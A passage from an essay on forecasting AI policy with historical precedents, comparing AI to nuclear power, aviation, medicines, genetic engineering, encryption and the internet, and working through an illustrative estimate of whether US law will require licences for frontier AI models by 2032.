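The researchers could check the third explanation by splitting the group whose precedents agree. Half would receive cases that share an obvious cause, like the five places that contained SARS, and half would receive cases with separate causes. If both halves became equally confident, people would be ignoring whether the cases share a cause.

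If nearly all the cases on a list ended the same way, showing people an evenly split set would mislead them, and lower confidence could be a mistake. The researchers should therefore use questions whose lists contain a reasonable number of each outcome, and record the base rate for each full list to compare with people's final probabilities.

The experiment would need many questions as well as many people. If 200 people answer the same ten questions, they produce 2,000 forecasts but only ten outcomes, and one surprise like the stabbing in December 2011 can spoil everyone's score. Having all four groups answer the same questions would reduce this problem, because a surprise would affect every group. Even so, Moore and colleagues needed 344 questions over three years to measure differences of about two points in overconfidence, so the experiment would be most practical inside an existing forecasting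 tournament.

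## Applying several precedents to AI

No published experiment seems to have given people several precedents for AI and measured their confidence before and after. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest attempt, a one-day workshop that the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. Twelve people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and explained how the world had got there. Over lunch they heard about machines that replaced workers, the slow economic effects of inventions such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. They then revised their explanations.

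The organisers thought people took a broader view in the afternoon. But by then the participants had spent an hour on the task, and they had received 30 pages about the historical cases before they arrived, so the cases could have influenced the morning discussion too. Nobody gave probabilities. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future organisers survey people before and after, and compare workshops with and without historical cases.

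Most published comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are about how to govern AI rather than how to forecast what will happen. They contain much of the material for a forecast, but a forecaster would have to add the remaining steps.

### Four technologies compared at RAND

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer lists likenesses and differences for each, much as Neustadt and May recommend, and then reduces the four technologies to a few features:

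| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no column for AI, because Vermeer thinks the answers depend on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, rules like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering, whose researchers agreed on safety rules among themselves, is a more promising model than encryption.

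Encryption is the cautionary precedent in this set. For about two decades the American government restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and American software companies lost customers abroad. The rules also left weak encryption in some products, and researchers were still finding the resulting security flaws in 2023.

These statements are conditional, which is a sensible way to use precedents that point in different directions. A forecast would also need estimates of how likely each version of AI is, and how likely a particular law is in each. Vermeer gives neither estimate, nor any similarity ratings.

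The choice of cases would also be a problem for a forecaster. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules. That makes them worth examining, but choosing cases this way leaves out technologies that nobody mentions in debates about regulation, including many that never had special rules.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology. The agency inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways that undermine this model.

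AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Most are commercial, and even most military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is the bomb.

Access to AI is also harder to restrict than access to nuclear weapons. A country can't build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced computer chips. A few companies dominate their production, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, rivals may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it.

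The third difference is that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a future superintelligence might change this, but consider the idea unproven.

The second difference matters most for their conclusion, because the IAEA system works by controlling an indispensable material. If chips can fill uranium's role well enough, much of the case for the comparison still holds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work on both sides. One study of arms control argues that governments could check compliance with an AI treaty if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Another proposes controlling chips but warns that they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a stolen model has no nuclear equivalent.

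Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and concluded that many of them don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some borrow concepts. For example, one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, to countries that could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A plan for AI that preserves one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. A third group argues that radical plans for AI deserve a hearing because serious politicians once discussed equally radical plans for atomic energy.

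This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban the comparison from policy discussions, but it doesn't justify using the comparison to forecast. A failed plan from 1946 can suggest what might go wrong with a new one, but a forecaster needs other plans, including successful ones, to estimate how often such plans fail. Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address and doesn't rate similarity, calculate a forecast or state a probability. The review also leaves out works that made no recommendations, so it can't show how many experts looked at the nuclear case and found nothing to use.

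The two sides also sometimes get the precedent's history wrong, which makes a list of differences between it and AI less reliable. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, objects to the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none, because most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. She also rejects the simple story that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The IAEA began work only in 1957, and several people involved early on thought they couldn't stop the spread.

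Horowitz and Kahn prefer other models to the nuclear one, including the agencies that oversee medicines and civil aviation. American companies need the government's approval before they can sell a new drug, so rejecting the nuclear comparison doesn't give forecasters a reason to expect that AI companies won't need a licence.

### If nothing resembles AI closely enough

People also compare AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, climate change, the human brain and aliens. Some of these are not precedents. Nobody has met aliens, for example, so that comparison has no outcome to match and can only help people picture what AI might be like.

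The other precedents fit different questions. Like electricity, AI has uses in almost every industry, and companies increasingly buy it from large suppliers instead of running their own equipment. But electrification caused little fear of mass unemployment, so the Industrial Revolution may be a better precedent for a forecast about jobs. British workers' real wages stagnated for roughly its first 50 years while factory owners prospered. Long lists of similarities and differences exist for all these comparisons, but they don't include ratings or forecasts.

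Some sceptics conclude that people should mostly stop arguing about AI by analogy. They mainly object that people choose comparisons for the impression they create. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous compares it with a chimpanzee raised in a human home, and someone who disagrees could pick a dog. Neither comparison is evidence of how an AI system will behave. The sceptics would rather discuss how the systems work and how they are changing.

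That leaves three things to forecast with: a model of causes, such as how much computing power companies can afford and what they gain from it; a trend, such as test scores over the past five years; and a proper reference class, for which someone has looked for every relevant case and not just the convenient ones. Most sceptics don't object to using a reference class of this kind.

The advice is sound for questions about how AI systems will behave, where engineers can run tests. It is less helpful for questions about how people will respond. A forecast about Congress has to draw on what Congress has done before, and knowledge of neural networks can't replace that. Extending a trend is also a comparison with the past, since it assumes that the next five years will resemble the last five.

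"AI is different" can be a fair objection to a precedent, but only if it comes with a reason. If someone uses it against every past case, no historical evidence could change their mind.

### Will American law require a licence by the end of 2032?

Several precedents can help forecasters with a question that will have a clear answer, such as whether US federal law will, by the end of 2032, require a company to get the government's permission before it develops or releases the most capable AI models.

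There appears to be no such requirement as of December 2026. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, but not to get its permission, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The six precedents are nuclear power, aviation, medicines, genetic engineering, encryption and the internet. For each one, the period measured begins in the year when people outside government and research could first buy or use the technology in the United States. It ends when federal law first required private companies to get permission, because of the technology itself, before making it or releasing it domestically. A rule that covered only the riskier products counts, because the question about AI is also limited to the most capable models.

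| Precedent | Start of public use | Permission first required | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1957, first large civilian power station | 1954 | Required before public use |
| Aviation | 1914, first scheduled passenger flights | 1926 | 12 |
| Medicines (synthetic drugs) | 1899, aspirin | 1938 | 39 |
| Genetic engineering | 1982, insulin from modified bacteria | 1987 | 5 |
| Encryption | 1977, first public government standard | Never | – |
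| Internet | 1989, first commercial access | Never | – |

Encryption is coded "never" because companies needed a licence to export strong products but could sell them freely at home. Genetic engineering is coded 1987, when the Department of Agriculture began requiring permits to release modified organisms that might harm plants. Insulin from modified bacteria needed approval in 1982, but this doesn't count because every new medicine did.

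For AI, the count starts in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The end of 2032 is then year 10, and AI has already reached year 4 without a licensing requirement. Nuclear power is the most popular precedent for regulating AI, but its licensing law came before the first power station opened, so it provides little evidence about what happens between years 4 and 10. The main calculation therefore excludes it.

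The next step is to list the similarities and differences between AI and each precedent. The ratings here use Green and Armstrong's scale from 0 to 10. They are illustrative, and a panel of experts might well choose different ones.

| Precedent | Main likeness to AI | Main difference | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | People fear a catastrophe | The government developed it and owned the fuel | 4 |
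| Aviation | Private companies sold it while it was still unreliable | The public could see each crash | 5 |
| Medicines | Effects are hard to predict before wide use | Each drug has a narrow purpose | 5 |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers themselves warned of the risks | Researchers agreed much more about what the risks were | 6 |
| Encryption | Anyone can copy the product, and security interests conflict with commercial ones | The possible harm is smaller | 7 |
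| Internet | Private companies spread an information technology | Its designers foresaw no serious danger to life | 5 |

Several of these entries follow Vermeer, who also points out a legal similarity between AI and encryption. American courts treated restrictions on publishing encryption software as a free-speech question, and AI developers could object to a licensing requirement on the same grounds.

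Without nuclear power, the ratings add up to 28. Only genetic engineering, rated 6, began to require permission between years 4 and 10, so the similarity-weighted share is 6 ÷ 28, or 21%.

### How far the forecast moves

Changing one decision at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | Chance of a licence |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Put nuclear power back in | 31% |
| Extend the deadline to the end of 2035 | 39% |
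| Drop encryption | 29% |
| Drop genetic engineering | 0% |
| Count encryption and the internet as one case rated 7 | 26% |
| Use antitoxins instead of synthetic drugs | 39% |
| Start AI's clock in 2020 | 23% |

Extending the deadline by three years nearly doubles the forecast because it brings in aviation. Dropping genetic engineering reduces the forecast to zero, even though a licence is possible. Combining encryption and the internet makes sense if their outcomes are correlated, which they may well be because both are information technologies that developed under the same laws in the same decades.

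Whether to switch to antitoxins depends on what counts as the same kind of case. American companies began selling diphtheria antitoxin around 1895, and a federal law required its makers to have a licence from 1902, so the gap is seven years instead of 39. Both codings of "medicines" follow the stated rule, but they lead to opposite answers for 2032.

Counting AI's years from 2020, when businesses could first pay to use OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, makes the present year 6 and the end of 2032 year 12. Genetic engineering then no longer counts, because its permits came too early, but aviation now does. The forecast is nearly the same but depends on an entirely different case, so the agreement between 21% and 23% is not evidence that the method is reliable.

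The weighted share also has a strange feature. It gives 21% for a licence by the end of 2027 too, because genetic engineering needed permits in year 5. One case can't show how the chance is spread over time. A simple remedy is to work out a yearly rate from all the years in which a licence could have arrived. After year 4, aviation went another 8 years until its licensing law, synthetic drugs 35 and genetic engineering 1. Encryption has gone 45 years without one and the internet 33. That makes three licences in 122 years, or about 2.5% a year. For the six years from 2027 to 2032:

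1 − (1 − 3/122)⁶ = 14%

This method gives a chance of about 2% for 2027 alone and 20% by the end of 2035, which is much more believable than a jump from 21% to 39%. The method weights the five cases equally and assumes that the rate never changes. Neither assumption is quite right, but with so few cases, a simpler method is less likely to fit their peculiarities.

The histories also suggest that deaths and industry support can change the rate. Congress passed the law on antitoxins after contaminated doses killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901. It passed the 1938 drug law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Aviation companies wanted federal rules, partly to convince the public that flying was safe. Some AI companies have also asked for rules, though people at the RAND workshop noted that large firms might want licences to keep out competitors.

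A forecaster can use this to split the question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that by 2032 the public blames AI for a disaster with many deaths. If the chance of a licence is 40% after such a disaster and 10% otherwise, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. These numbers are also invented, but splitting the question lets people argue separately about how likely a disaster is and whether Congress would act after one.

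A starting estimate of 15% to 20% would be defensible. It leaves out current circumstances, such as bills before Congress and the 2028 presidential election. A forecaster who knows these well should adjust the estimate and write down why. Someone who raises it to 70% should be able to name the cause that sets AI apart from encryption and the internet, and lowering it to 1% should come with an explanation of why AI won't follow the same course as aviation.

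### How forecasts about AI have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

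The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows concern scores on standard tests of AI models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
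| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. A forecast that gave this outcome a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so it is fairer to say that the forecasters missed one large change than that they made four separate mistakes. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

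Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A forecaster who had concluded that technology always moves faster than people think would have done even worse on these questions.

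Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This somewhat supports relying on past rates, but many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit such rules. The published summary doesn't give separate results for AI, where a rule of no change would have failed badly.

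MATH scores had surprised forecasters before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest to predict scores on the same test. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the actual score was 50.3%, which the forecasters had thought very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The two accounts disagree about whether experts or superforecasters had made the larger mistakes.

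More recent forecasts have been too low on some measures and too high on others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public attention to AI grew more slowly than forecast. Three of the organisation's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but even they overestimated progress on some tests, including one on fixing software and one on AI research tasks.

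### When a trend breaks

A past rate is useful only while its causes stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024 the company's o3 model scored about 76%. Unlike the earlier models, it had learned to work through problems at length before answering. More results from the earlier models would have made the forecast more confident but no more accurate, just as forecasters would have learned little about COVID-19 from a sixth city that contained SARS.

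Trends can also break downwards. In the 1960s American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly, and President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever had them, as Vermeer notes, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Fear of such a spread was one reason governments negotiated the 1968 treaty against it, so the forecast may have helped to prevent what it described. Forecasts of AI disasters could likewise change the outcome of the licensing question.

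Some precedents remain useful even after a sudden jump in what AI can do. Congress still passes laws in the same way, and courts still protect free speech. The 122 years of licensing history therefore remain relevant to how quickly American politicians act, though less so if AI changes politics or causes harm much faster than aircraft and medicines did.

One way to allow for a break is to give it a probability of its own:

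forecast = (1 − b) × chance from precedents + b × chance if the pattern breaks

Here b is the chance that the old pattern no longer applies. Even a forecaster who is sure that AI will break the pattern has to judge whether the break would make a licence more or less likely. With the 14% from the yearly rate and a b of 25%, the forecast rises to 23% if a break would mean public alarm and a 50% chance of a licence. If a break would mean that thousands of small groups can build powerful models, licensing a few companies would seem pointless. The chance of a licence after a break might then be 5%, and the forecast would fall to 12%.
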